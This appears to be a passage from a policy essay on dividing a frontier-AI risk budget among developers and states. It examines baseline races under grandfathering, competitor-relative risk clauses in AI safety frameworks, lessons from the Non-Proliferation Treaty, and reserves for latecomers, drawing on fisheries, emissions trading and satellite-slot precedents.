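Under grandfathering, a developer's activity before the record closes determines its allowance for as long as the rule lasts. Suppose A learns that the regulator will use next year's risk as the baseline, and raises its own risk from 120 units to 180. The baselines then add up to 260, so A's allowance rises from 60 units to 69.2, while B's falls from 30 to 23.1 and C's from 10 to 7.7, though neither B nor C has changed anything. A runs the extra risk for one year and gets the extra 9.2 units every year afterwards, possibly for a very long time. When New Zealand introduced tradable fishing quotas in 1986, for example, it allocated them "in perpetuity", as *How do catch patterns respond to changes in international prices* explains.

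B and C can work this out too. The table shows the allowance each developer gets if each can only double its present risk or leave it unchanged.

| Developer | Nobody doubles | It alone doubles | The other two double | All three double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 units | 75 units | 42.9 units | 60 units |
| B | 30 units | 46.2 units | 17.6 units | 30 units |
| C | 10 units | 18.2 units | 5.3 units | 10 units |

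Each developer gets a larger allowance by doubling, whatever the other two do. If all three double, they get the same allowances as if none had, but present risk rises from 200 units to 400. This is a prisoner's dilemma as long as the extra activity costs a developer something, but less than the extra allowance is worth. Each developer then does better by doubling, whatever the others do, but all three would be better off if none did.

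The rush does lasting damage even if it ends within a year. The rule was supposed to cut risk from 200 units a year to 100. One year at 400 units adds 200 units of risk, which the rule would take two years to offset.

Economists use the same structure to explain overfishing. In the standard model, which Banzhaf, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Tests of the Tragedy of the Commons*, set out and tested, each boat's share of the catch is proportional to its share of the fishing effort. Applied to a fixed budget, the model gives the reward for a small increase in a developer's baseline:

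extra allowance per extra unit = (budget ÷ sum of all baselines) × (1 − developer's share).

The reward is smaller for larger developers because their growth partly dilutes their own share. A would gain 0.2 units, B 0.35 and C 0.45, while D, which has no share to dilute, would gain 0.5. The smallest developers therefore have the strongest reason to rush, and D might put a model into service before its safeguards were ready, just to get into the record.

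Banzhaf and colleagues found that data from Norwegian boats catching cod and other whitefish were inconsistent with the model's predictions. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people overused a shared resource when they couldn't communicate, but were able to avoid this when they could talk or set up rules. Three or four AI developers could easily talk, but an agreement to hold back would invite the kind of competition lawsuit that consumers have already brought against four AI companies.

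### Clam boats, refrigerants and power stations

There was a well-documented rush among clam boats off the American east coast. From 1979, regulators controlled fishing for surf clams and ocean quahogs partly by limiting the hours each boat could work. In the mid-1980s, talks began on giving surf clam boats individual quotas, which are tradable shares of the annual catch. It was clear from the start that the quotas would be free and based on past catches. Regulators had issued no new licences since 1979, but some licensed boats were idle. *A Tale of Two Clams* (2005), by the economist Sylvia Brandt, describes how their owners sent them back to sea to build up a catch record. The median number of active boats rose from 119 in 1980–84 to 138 in 1985–89. It fell to 56 after the quotas took effect in 1990 and owners could trade them separately from the boats.

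Brandt compared surf clams with quahogs, for which nobody expected quotas during the talks. Productivity fell by 5.5% in the surf clam fishery over that period and by 1.2% in the quahog fishery. The boat counts are stronger evidence than these figures, which cover only about five years in each period, and surf clam productivity had varied a lot from year to year. But the boat counts may also have another explanation, because regulators cut each surf clam boat's permitted hours by 88% between 1983 and 1986, which gave anyone with an idle boat a reason to use it regardless of quotas.

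The clam rush happened under an annual catch limit, and catches rose only slightly, so wasted capital made up much of the cost. AI developers would be rushing to raise their baselines before any limit on total risk was in place, and their rush would directly increase the danger.

David Bevan, a Canadian fisheries official, told a parliamentary committee that he couldn't recall owners building up capacity in anticipation of quotas, because doing so was risky (openparliament.ca). The difference between his account and the clam fishery's may come down to cost. The clam owners only had to put existing boats to work, whereas Bevan was thinking of owners who would have to buy bigger ones. If so, an AI developer would be more likely to join a rush if it could move chips from serving customers to research than if it had to build a data centre.

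Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, whether countries could inflate a baseline depended on the base year. HCFCs are refrigerant gases that do less damage to ozone than the CFCs they replaced. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Annex C*, developed countries' baseline for HCFC production depends mainly on 1989 output. Negotiators agreed on HCFC controls only in the 1990s, when it was too late to inflate that figure.

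Developing countries' baselines were set in years that had not yet happened. The original schedule would have frozen their production at its 2015 level, according to EPA's *Montreal Adjustment*. In September 2007, under UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties changed the baseline to the average of 2009 and 2010, with a freeze in 2013. Factories still had more than a year to expand before the base years began.

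The Environmental Investigation Agency's *An Early Freeze to Stop the Warming* (2007), a campaign group's briefing for that meeting, had recommended 2007 as the base year because the group feared that countries would inflate their real or reported output. The briefing estimated that Chinese factories could already make 368,000 tonnes a year, more than the whole world had produced in 2005. It also showed CFC consumption in one unnamed developing country rising just before and during 1995–97, the base years for CFCs. One country chosen by a campaign group is weak evidence of a general pattern, and the briefing predicts inflated HCFC output but does not measure it.

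Rising HCFC output before 2010 wouldn't show that anyone was racing for a baseline, because output was also rising for other reasons. The group projected growth of 10.9% a year under the old schedule, which by itself would make the 2009–10 average about 30% higher than the 2007 level. Some factories could also earn carbon credits by destroying a by-product of HCFC-22, the most common of these gases, and the credits brought in more money than sales of the gas.

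Europe's first carbon caps relied on companies' own reports, so companies could inflate their baselines without emitting more. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement*, found that emissions in the first two years were about 3% below the number of allowances. Such a surplus can come from genuine cuts as well as exaggerated estimates. Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, estimated what each country would have emitted without the scheme. Over 2005–07 they found about 280 million excess allowances and 247 million tonnes of genuine cuts. They also found "emissions inflation", meaning emissions above their no-scheme estimates.

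In an earlier version of that work, *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, Di Maria, Anderson and Convery put this inflation at about 119 million tonnes, or 2%, and genuine cuts at only 107 million. They suggested that uncertainty about how governments would allocate future allowances might have contributed to the inflation. The estimate of genuine cuts more than doubled between the two versions, so these figures depend heavily on the model.

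Exaggeration would be even easier with AI, because nobody can measure the true risk. A developer would want a high estimate for the base year and a low one every year after that. The regulator can remove much of this incentive by requiring the same method for every year. Suppose A persuades the regulator to adopt a method that doubles its estimated risk from 120 units to 240. Its allowance rises from 60 units to 75, but the method also doubles its later estimates, so A can create only 37.5 units of true risk.

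### Why updating restarts the race

Governments rarely keep one baseline forever. If the regulator recalculates baselines every few years from recent activity, which economists call updating, activity in each period affects the next allowance, and the incentive to raise baselines returns. Suppose A improves its safeguards and uses only 40 of its 60 units, while B and C use all of theirs. Recorded use totals 80 units, so at the next update A gets 50 units, B 37.5 and C 12.5. A loses 10 units to its rivals because it became safer, and would have kept them if it had used its 20 spare units on something of little value.

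Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, used a two-period model to find the most efficient allocation rules. If the price of allowances is set outside the scheme, the most efficient allocation doesn't depend on anything a company chose to do in the first period. If the total is fixed and the price adjusts within the scheme, allowances can be proportional to earlier emissions but must not depend on earlier output. When emissions earn future allowances, every company is willing to pay more for the right to emit, so the price rises, but the cap still limits total emissions. In the example, A could sell its 20 spare units at a price that included their value for the buyer's future baseline, and recover at least part of its loss.

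This result makes updating less worrying under an enforced budget with trading. It doesn't help with the first rush, because there is no cap before the rule begins. It also assumes the regulator can measure what it caps. A schedule fixed in advance, such as the ten-year move from existing shares to equal ones described earlier, avoids the problem with updating because later activity can't change the schedule.

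### What the remedies cost

The most reliable way to prevent a rush is to set a cut-off date that has already passed when developers first hear of the rule. A would then gain nothing by jumping to 180 units. Brandt recommends setting a cut-off date before talks on quotas begin, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 used a 1967 cut-off for nuclear tests. For AI, a safe date would probably have to be earlier than July 2026, when employees of frontier companies publicly called for work on pacing.

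An early baseline date favours whoever was ahead at the time. Records also get worse further back. The regulator might be able to reconstruct a developer's past compute, but nobody kept accounts of catastrophic risk. And the date works only if developers believe it will hold. If they expect lobbying to replace it with a later one, they still have a reason to expand.

Averaging the baseline over several years reduces the gain from a late jump. With a three-year average, A's single year at 180 units gives it a baseline of 140 and an allowance of 63.6 units, a gain of 3.6 instead of 9.2. But if A has three years' notice, it can get the full 9.2 by keeping its risk at 180 units throughout, which exposes the world to the extra 60 units in each of the three years. Averaging also hurts recent entrants. If C had started only in the last of the three years, its average would be 6.7 units and its allowance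 3.6 instead of 10.

A regulator can also replace each company's own emissions history with an industry benchmark, like the standard emission rate in the American sulphur programme. The EU scheme applied benchmarks to many industrial products in its third phase, from 2013. *Free allocations in EU ETS Phase 3*, by Sartor, Lecourt and Palliere, found evidence that the new rules would reward installations with better emissions performance, as intended. A benchmark removes the gain from being dirtier than average, but a company can still raise its baseline by producing more. Frontier AI research also has no standard product like a tonne of cement. If the regulator used compute as the unit instead, developers would race to use more chips.

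Another option is to count growth after the announcement at a discount. If the regulator counted a quarter of it, A's extra 60 units would add 15 to its baseline and bring its allowance to 62.8. A 100% discount is the same as a cut-off on the day of the announcement, and a smaller discount leaves some reward for rushing. Any discount also penalises a small developer that is growing because it has found customers. Developers with good contacts in government may hear of the plan early and expand before the discount applies.

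Brandt adds that regulators should give quotas to firms instead of boats, because the surf clam rule gave owners a reason to keep every boat working. An AI regulator could record activity by developer instead of by model, so that no developer keeps an outdated model in service to protect its allowance. This takes little effort, but it doesn't stop a developer from expanding its total activity.

### Measuring risk against competitors

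AI developers can push up the level of risk that other developers accept, even without a risk budget. They often judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as a world without the model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines developers that use a competitor's model as the baseline. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to such comparisons explicitly or implicitly.

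Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which it rewrote in February 2026, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be "small". In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set more conditions. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the other developer's behaviour, judge that its own change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 allowed weaker security for a model if it was no more capable than public models that also had weaker security.

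A baseline of this kind tends to move only upwards. When one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, its competitors gain a reason to weaken theirs. A safer release later doesn't remove that reason while the first model remains available, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would keep its safeguards stronger than the worst developer's, but would still let it weaken them most of the way to that level.

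European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for the next. The AI clauses have the opposite effect because they allow a comparison with the least careful developer.

Small steps can add up to a large increase even if every developer is honest. If each decision raises total risk by 2%, 35 decisions double it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers also use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and the state of the world in an earlier year. With no common baseline, absolute risk could rise without anyone noticing.

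The claim that matching a competitor adds little risk is most plausible for misuse, since a terrorist may already have access to the competitor's model. But Williams and colleagues argue that the terrorist may not know about that model, may find it hard to switch, or may gain from using both. The claim is much weaker for loss of control, where each additional unsafe system is another chance of disaster. If B relaxed its safeguards until its risk equalled A's, B's risk would rise from 60 units to 120 and the total from 200 to 260. Developers also know little about their competitors' safeguards, some of which are secret, and can easily underestimate them.

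If a regulator later based allowances on each developer's past recorded risk, these clauses would make the rush worse. A developer that weakened its safeguards to match a competitor would save money now and receive a larger allowance later. One developer could weaken its safeguards first to raise its own baseline, and a competitor could then follow without breaking its published policy. The law may not prevent this. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU's AI Act allows companies to compare safety risks with those of competitors, though the Act's code of practice appears to permit the comparison for security risks when the other model is open.

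### Telling a race for shares from ordinary competition

AI developers already have commercial reasons to expand quickly, and no rule yet offers them an allowance, so their current growth is not evidence of a race to raise baselines. Once a rule was under discussion, a developer might double its compute to win customers, gain a technical lead or get a larger allowance.

Brandt's comparison of clams suggests that one way to detect a rush is to track a similar activity that the rule won't count. If the proposed baseline were compute used for capabilities research, ordinary competition should increase both that compute and the compute used to serve customers, while a race for shares would mainly increase research compute. Auditors could check whether companies had started to relabel product work as capabilities research, the reverse of what they would do under a cap. Auditors could also look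 for training runs that led to no product and taught the developer little.

Timing would also help distinguish a race for shares from ordinary commercial growth. A race should begin when the rule becomes likely and fade once the baseline period ends, whereas customer demand should not fall just because that period has ended. Developers' response to a change in the proposal would be stronger evidence. If the regulator switched the proposed baseline from compute to users and developers immediately began giving away accounts, commercial motives alone probably wouldn't explain it.

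There are too few developers for any of this to be a statistical test, and the comparison group may also respond to the rule. Norway introduced individual fishing rights for large boats in 2003 but not for small ones. Banzhaf and colleagues found that the large boats moved away from the behaviour the overfishing model predicts, while the small boats may have moved towards it. AI companies exempt from a first rule might likewise expand in case a later one covered them. To detect any of these changes, the regulator would need records from before anyone expected the rule. It would also need those records to set an early cut-off date.

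## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty show about favouring the states that came first?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known agreement that gives some states a lasting advantage for having acted before a cut-off date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, 18 months after the cut-off, so no state could rush a test to qualify. However many weapons India builds, it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, because it first tested a device in 1974.

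### What each group promised

The text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA) shows how far the duties of the two groups differ.

| Subject | Nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | Must not hand them over or help others to make them | Must not receive them, make them or seek help in making them |
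| Inspection (Article III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept it for all their civilian nuclear material |
| Peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) | Equal right to it | Equal right to it, and a claim to technical co-operation |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith |
| Amendments (Article VIII) | Each can block any amendment | Can block one only while on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

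The non-nuclear states' promises are also more precise than the nuclear states'. The first non-nuclear members had to start negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and have them in effect within 18 months of starting. In Article VI, the nuclear states promise only to pursue negotiations aimed at ending the arms race "at an early date" and at nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or number of warheads, and no inspectors check compliance.

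### Why did most states accept second rank?

Fear of further spread was a large part of why countries without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that an American president in the 1970s would face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. A country that gave up the bomb gained if its neighbours gave it up too, and it didn't have to rely on their promises alone, because IAEA inspectors would check their nuclear material.

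South Africa had built a small nuclear arsenal, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after dismantling it. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, told the treaty's 1995 conference that his country had done this because it saw the treaty as a guarantee of its security. Du Preez (2026), who was one of the country's delegates, reports in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that Nzo accepted criticism of the treaty's inequities as valid but would not put that security at risk. Nzo's government took office in 1994, so he was explaining its predecessor's decision. Still, the argument is sound for any state that fears its neighbours getting nuclear weapons more than it resents the great powers having them.

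Members also expected help with nuclear power, and most of them gave up little in return because they could not realistically have built a weapon. Rich countries that could have built one are more informative cases. West Germany, Italy and Switzerland objected in the 1960s to a treaty of unlimited length. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, write that the two superpowers wanted a permanent treaty but had to back down because too many states refused to bind themselves forever without firm guarantees of disarmament. The compromise was a 25-year term, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

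### What the others gave up in 1995

That date gave the states without weapons something to bargain with. If the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, the others could refuse to renew the treaty or renew it only briefly. Before the 1995 conference, South African officials listed the possible extensions. Besides an indefinite extension, the parties could have chosen one final fixed period, periods that renewed automatically unless members objected, periods that each needed a positive vote, or periods that depended on conditions such as progress in disarmament. An early South African memorandum favoured positive votes every 15 years, which would have required the nuclear powers to win votes in 2010 and 2025.

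The United States wanted the treaty extended without limit or conditions, and got this by consensus on 11 May 1995. Support beforehand had been uncertain. Canada said that 103 of the 175 delegations had signed in favour, but didn't publish the list, and du Preez thinks many of those that signed would have voted differently in public. Two advocacy groups counted 63 to 73 delegations for unconditional extension and about 92 that preferred something else or were undecided.

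In exchange, the other states received a declaration of principles on disarmament, a stronger process for the five-yearly reviews, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, judged that without these side decisions possibly as many as a third of the parties would have refused to agree. Craig and his co-authors point out that none of the disarmament pledges was binding, and conclude that the non-nuclear states gave up their only leverage.

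That conclusion is mostly right, but the leverage was weaker than it looked. If the treaty had lapsed, each state's neighbours would have been free to build nuclear weapons, so carrying out the threat would have hurt the states that made it. For this reason, South Africa rejected any extension that might end. A vote on renewal gives states strong leverage only if they can accept the treaty ending.

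One of the 1995 promises was to complete a ban on nuclear tests, which the non-nuclear states had wanted since before 1968. Craig and colleagues observe that by the mid-1990s the major nuclear powers had done enough tests to supply their weapons programmes with data for the foreseeable future. A ban would therefore restrict newcomers more than the major powers. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it was still not in force in 2026. Frontier AI developers could similarly offer to ban a kind of experiment after learning what they needed from it.

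### Restraint among latecomers, little return from the first five

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The treaty had 91 parties in 1975, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, and has since grown to 191. Craig and colleagues add that no state other than North Korea and Iran is known to have started a weapons programme since the Cold War ended.

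The treaty isn't the only reason for this. Kennedy was describing a danger rather than making a testable forecast, and many countries had other reasons to forgo nuclear weapons, such as cost or the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Craig and colleagues attribute the limited spread of nuclear weapons after 1990 mostly to American power. During the Cold War, Washington tolerated the nuclear ambitions of useful partners such as Pakistan. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Washington could put pressure on everyone, and states that resisted had no other superpower to turn to. South Africa is a partial counterexample. President Bill Clinton and Colin Powell, a recently retired general, each wrote to Nelson Mandela in February 1995 to ask for his support, but du Preez found no evidence that American pressure changed the South African government's position. Du Preez helped draft that position, so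 he isn't a neutral witness.

The record on disarmament is worse than the fall in warhead numbers suggests. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 it had 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook. Most of the decline followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, in which the non-nuclear states had no vote. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, had already grown by about 130 warheads in a year to 9,745. The treaty sets no numerical limits on warheads, so China, which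 has about 620, does not breach one by expanding its arsenal faster than any other state.

Other states, frustrated with this record, wrote a treaty with equal rules. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted by the UN in 2017, bans every party from developing, possessing or threatening to use them. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a report from the UN's news service, says the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it binds none of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, though unequal, at least limits what its nuclear-armed members may hand to others.

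The NPT's review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time running. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving the reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

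The failure is therefore weak evidence that latecomers are rejecting their status, and the drafts are more revealing. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that an early draft included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, and that the fourth revision left it out. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. They would have had more to lose by doing this if the 1995 conference had kept a renewal vote. Without one, the treaty continued regardless, and the next review is not due until 2031.

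Defenders of the treaty can fairly say that its unequal terms produced restraint. A world with 25 nuclear powers would probably have been more dangerous for the non-nuclear states too, so they might reasonably prefer an unfair treaty. Critics can reply that the restraint came almost entirely from the non-nuclear states. Both are largely right, and the treaty's terms help explain why. They backed the latecomers' duties with deadlines, inspections and export bans, but required the first five nuclear states only to negotiate. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called the 2026 failure "another blow to the grand bargain", in which other states forgo weapons if the nuclear states move towards disarmament. The bargain has lasted more than half a century without much movement towards disarmament, so an incumbent could conclude that it need not keep its side.

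### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Several writers have suggested copying the NPT for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a detailed version. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and monitor whether states met them. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would forbid members to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The export ban is modelled on Article III of the NPT, which bars exports of nuclear material to non-nuclear states unless inspectors can track it.

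A compliant state would get permission to buy advanced chips in the quantities that frontier training needs. It would have to track its chips and regulate its developers, for example by requiring them to report large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft and share safety test results. The agency would also promote research and the sharing of benefits. A state that fell short would lose access to new chips but could regain it by complying.

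Belfield thinks the threat would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state can't stockpile them as it might uranium. The agreement would need only a few active members, since the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also leave almost all ordinary computing unaffected, because it covers fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced.

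He acknowledges that critics may object, as they do to the NPT, that the agreement unfairly divides states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability from those that are not. His version is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because access depends on a state's conduct, which it can change, rather than on what it did before 1967. But the chip producers would probably have the most influence over the standards, and the proposal has no equivalent of Article VI, so they would not have to promise to reduce their lead.

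The agreement also wouldn't divide a fixed budget. If South in the running example complied, D could buy its chips and add its planned 40 units, while A, B and C carried on as before. Total risk would be 240 units unless the new safety standards reduced it. A risk budget would need a quota for each state as well as permission to buy chips.

### How far does the analogy reach?

A test explosion is a much clearer marker than anything available for AI, because it is a distinct event that instruments in other countries can usually detect. Even so, the treaty's criterion missed Israel, which has never openly tested a weapon or admitted to having any. An AI treaty would have to rely on something like training compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have depended on figures that developers report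 themselves. Chips that reliably measured their own use would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common.

Frontier training compute also grows quickly, doubling about every six months according to Ansari. If a treaty gave special status to states whose developers had reached the 2026 level, the largest models five years later would use about 1,000 times as much compute. Whether a state had qualified in 2026 would then indicate very little about present danger, yet the privileged states would keep their status, which would have become more valuable with every generation of models. The five nuclear-weapon states could likewise modernise their weapons without qualifying again, but the 1967 cutoff is still a better indicator of danger because a bomb from that year would still destroy a city today.

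Companies own most frontier AI, unlike nuclear weapons, which belong to governments. If North promised to halve its allowance, it would have to force A and B to comply, and both could lobby against the cut or move data centres abroad. But companies also want customers, and A can sell its products to people in South. South could therefore get some of AI's benefits without a developer of its own, and much sooner than the NPT's poorer members got nuclear power stations.

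Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. The NPT could offer non-nuclear states nuclear power without nuclear weapons, though the machines that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb. The same AI model may help a chemist design a drug and a terrorist make a poison. A state that agreed to stay away from the AI frontier might therefore give up economic growth as well as a dangerous capability, and would want more in return.

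An allowance also permits activity that creates risk even when everyone means well, whereas the NPT tolerates possession of a weapon that normally does its worst harm only if someone decides to use it. If North held 90 units for 25 years and used them all, it would expose everybody to about a 2.2% chance of catastrophe. The difference is one of degree, since more than 2,000 nuclear warheads are on high alert and accidents can happen. But asking South to consent to a stated probability of disaster from North's routine business is asking more than consent to another country's unused missiles. A budget would have one advantage over the NPT here, which is that it would set a numerical limit on the incumbents.

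### When might a latecomer agree?

Second rank could still be worth accepting if it brought benefits a state could not get by staying out. The NPT's benefits became less exclusive in 2008, when the main nuclear exporters made an exception to their usual rule and let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty. A useful offer to South might include chips for hospitals and businesses, access to North's best models on fair terms, and help in testing them. If A already sells the same models to anyone who pays, offering access to them gives South little reason to join.

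A latecomer would also want a promise with numbers and dates. Under the ten-year move to equal shares described earlier, North's allowance would fall from 90 units to 50, at 4 units a year. South's would rise from zero to 25, not counting anything it received from a reserve. By the fifth year North should be down to 70 units. Any state could check whether North had kept to the schedule, provided someone could measure the risk or an agreed substitute such as compute.

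The promise needs a penalty that doesn't also punish the states it protects. If North used 80 units in the fifth year, the total would be 110. Releasing South from its own limit would give South some satisfaction but increase the danger to everyone. The treaty could instead cut North's next allowance by two units for each unit of excess, from 66 to 46, and give 10 of those 20 units to East and South. The total in the sixth year would then be 90, which would make up for the excess, and the other states would gain from North's breach.

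Renewal votes could be designed in the same way. The allowances would expire every few years, and if the members failed to agree on new ones, the budget would stay at 100 units and each developer would get 25. South could then reject a bad offer without bringing back unlimited risk, an option the non-nuclear states did not have in 1995. North should have no veto over this fallback, because the NPT shows that a privileged state has little reason to amend terms that favour it.

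North could still leave. The NPT lets any party withdraw on three months' notice, and no court can compel a great power to stay in a treaty. Withholding chips might deter North if its developers depended on factories elsewhere, as American companies depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Belfield expects those suppliers to co-operate partly because they are American allies, so they may be willing to cut off a latecomer but not the United States. South would therefore be wise to agree to a first term of two or three years, and to accept a longer one only if North had reduced its share.

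## What should be set aside for developers and states that arrive late?

If a regulator gives out all 100 units on the first day, a developer that arrives later can get an allowance only if an existing holder gives up units. Holders will resist this more each year, because they will have hired staff, built data centres and signed up customers in the expectation of keeping their units. Holding back some of the budget at the start is therefore easier than recovering it later. The table shows three ways to give D an allowance in the running example, all starting from grandfathered shares.

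| Rule | A | B | C | Open to latecomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget given out | 60 units | 30 units | 10 units | 0 units |
| Fixed reserve | 51 units | 25.5 units | 8.5 units | 15 units |
| Shares shrink 5% a year: after 5 years | 46.4 units | 23.2 units | 7.7 units | 22.6 units |
| Shares shrink 5% a year: after 10 years | 35.9 units | 18 units | 6 units | 40.1 units |
| D exempt from limits for a time | 36 units | 18 units | 6 units | 40 units, all for D |

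With a fixed reserve, the regulator divides only 85 units among A, B and C, so each gets 15% less than it otherwise would. D can claim up to 15 of the 40 units it wants. It would have to plan something smaller or safer, or buy the other 25 units from its rivals for $2.5 billion, at the price of $100 million a unit used earlier. If a fifth developer, E, arrives a year later, the reserve will be empty and the frontier will again be closed to newcomers.

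Unused reserve units should lapse at the end of each year. If the regulator added this year's 15 to next year's budget, the developers could create 115 units of risk in that year. If the units lapse and D arrives in the sixth year, the unused reserve will have prevented up to 75 units of risk by then, but A, B and C will have forgone whatever useful work they would have done with those units.

### Europe's reserve for new plants

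The best-documented reserve is in the EU Emissions Trading System. In the scheme's first years, each member state chose the size of its own reserve, and some worried about running out. Germany promised that if its reserve ran out, a state-owned bank would buy allowances on the market for any new plant that needed them. An AI regulator could make a similar promise to D, but it would have to buy the units from A, B and C, who would know about the promise.

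From 2013 to 2020 the EU had a single reserve for the whole bloc, equal to 5% of all allowances, or about 780 million. It sold 300 million of these to fund demonstrations of carbon capture and new renewable technology, which left about 480 million for entrants. Plants could apply if they got their first emissions permit after 30 June 2011 or if they had substantially expanded. Applicants received allowances in the order they applied, in amounts set by an industry benchmark. New power stations got none for generating electricity, since by then most power companies had to buy their allowances.

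Entrants claimed well under half of the 480 million. This shows how hard it is to predict the number of latecomers, but not that the reserve was badly designed, because Europe's economy was weak and few companies were building factories. Part of the leftover went into the reserve for 2021 to 2030. Setting aside 5% didn't cripple the incumbents, which is encouraging, but the reserve in the example is three times that share. A typical new factory also needed only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas D alone wants 40% of the risk budget.

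In the American sulphur programme, regulators withheld about 2.8% of the allowances each year, auctioned most of them, and returned the money to the companies they had withheld them from. Newcomers had to pay, but they didn't have to persuade a competitor to sell. Without an auction, D could buy only from the companies it hopes to overtake, so guaranteed access to one might matter more to it than a discount.

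### Who got the orbital slots?

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stays over the same point on the ground. Satellites that use the same frequencies must keep some distance apart, so good positions are scarce. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that co-ordinates radio frequencies, shares out these positions under two systems.

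Most satellite frequencies go to whichever state files first. A state files for an orbital position, negotiates with the states that filed before it, and gains protection from those that file later. It loses its place if it doesn't put a satellite into use within seven years.

In the 1970s developing countries complained that rich countries would take the best orbital positions before anyone else could afford a satellite. The ITU responded by planning some frequencies in advance, adopting plans for satellite television in 1977 and 1983 and for communications satellites in 1988. The 1988 plan gave every member state at least one position and 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction for serving its own territory. A state keeps its place in that plan even if it never launches a satellite.

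Many of the planned positions have stayed empty, because a satellite that serves only one poor country rarely pays for itself. The reserved rights have also lost value, because the ITU let other operators add satellites around the planned ones, which increased interference for some of the countries that were waiting. In 2019 it had to give the worst affected countries priority to file for new positions. A guaranteed place protects a latecomer when others rush to claim positions, but it doesn't supply the money or technology to use it. Without chips or engineers, South could do little with 15 units except sell them.

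First come, first served led to a different problem, known as paper satellites, in which operators and states filed for satellites that might never exist. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, filed for 16 positions in the late 1980s. After other operators objected, it obtained six and leased some of them out. In 1997 the ITU began to require evidence that a project was real, such as the names of the manufacturer and the launch company, and it later charged fees for filings. The practice continues in lower orbits. Falle, Wright, Boley and Byers counted filings for more than a million satellites between 2017 and 2022, including a single filing from Rwanda for over 300,000.

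A free reserve of AI risk would attract paper developers in the same way. Someone could register a company in South, claim the 15 units and rent them to A. To prevent this, the regulator could ask for proof of chips, staff and secure premises before it released any units, and forbid holders to transfer them for several years. It could also release the units in stages. The ITU has done something similar for large satellite constellations since 2019. Operators must have 10% of their satellites in orbit two years after the seven-year deadline, half five years after it and all of them seven years after it, or accept a smaller constellation.

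### Why forfeit works badly for risk

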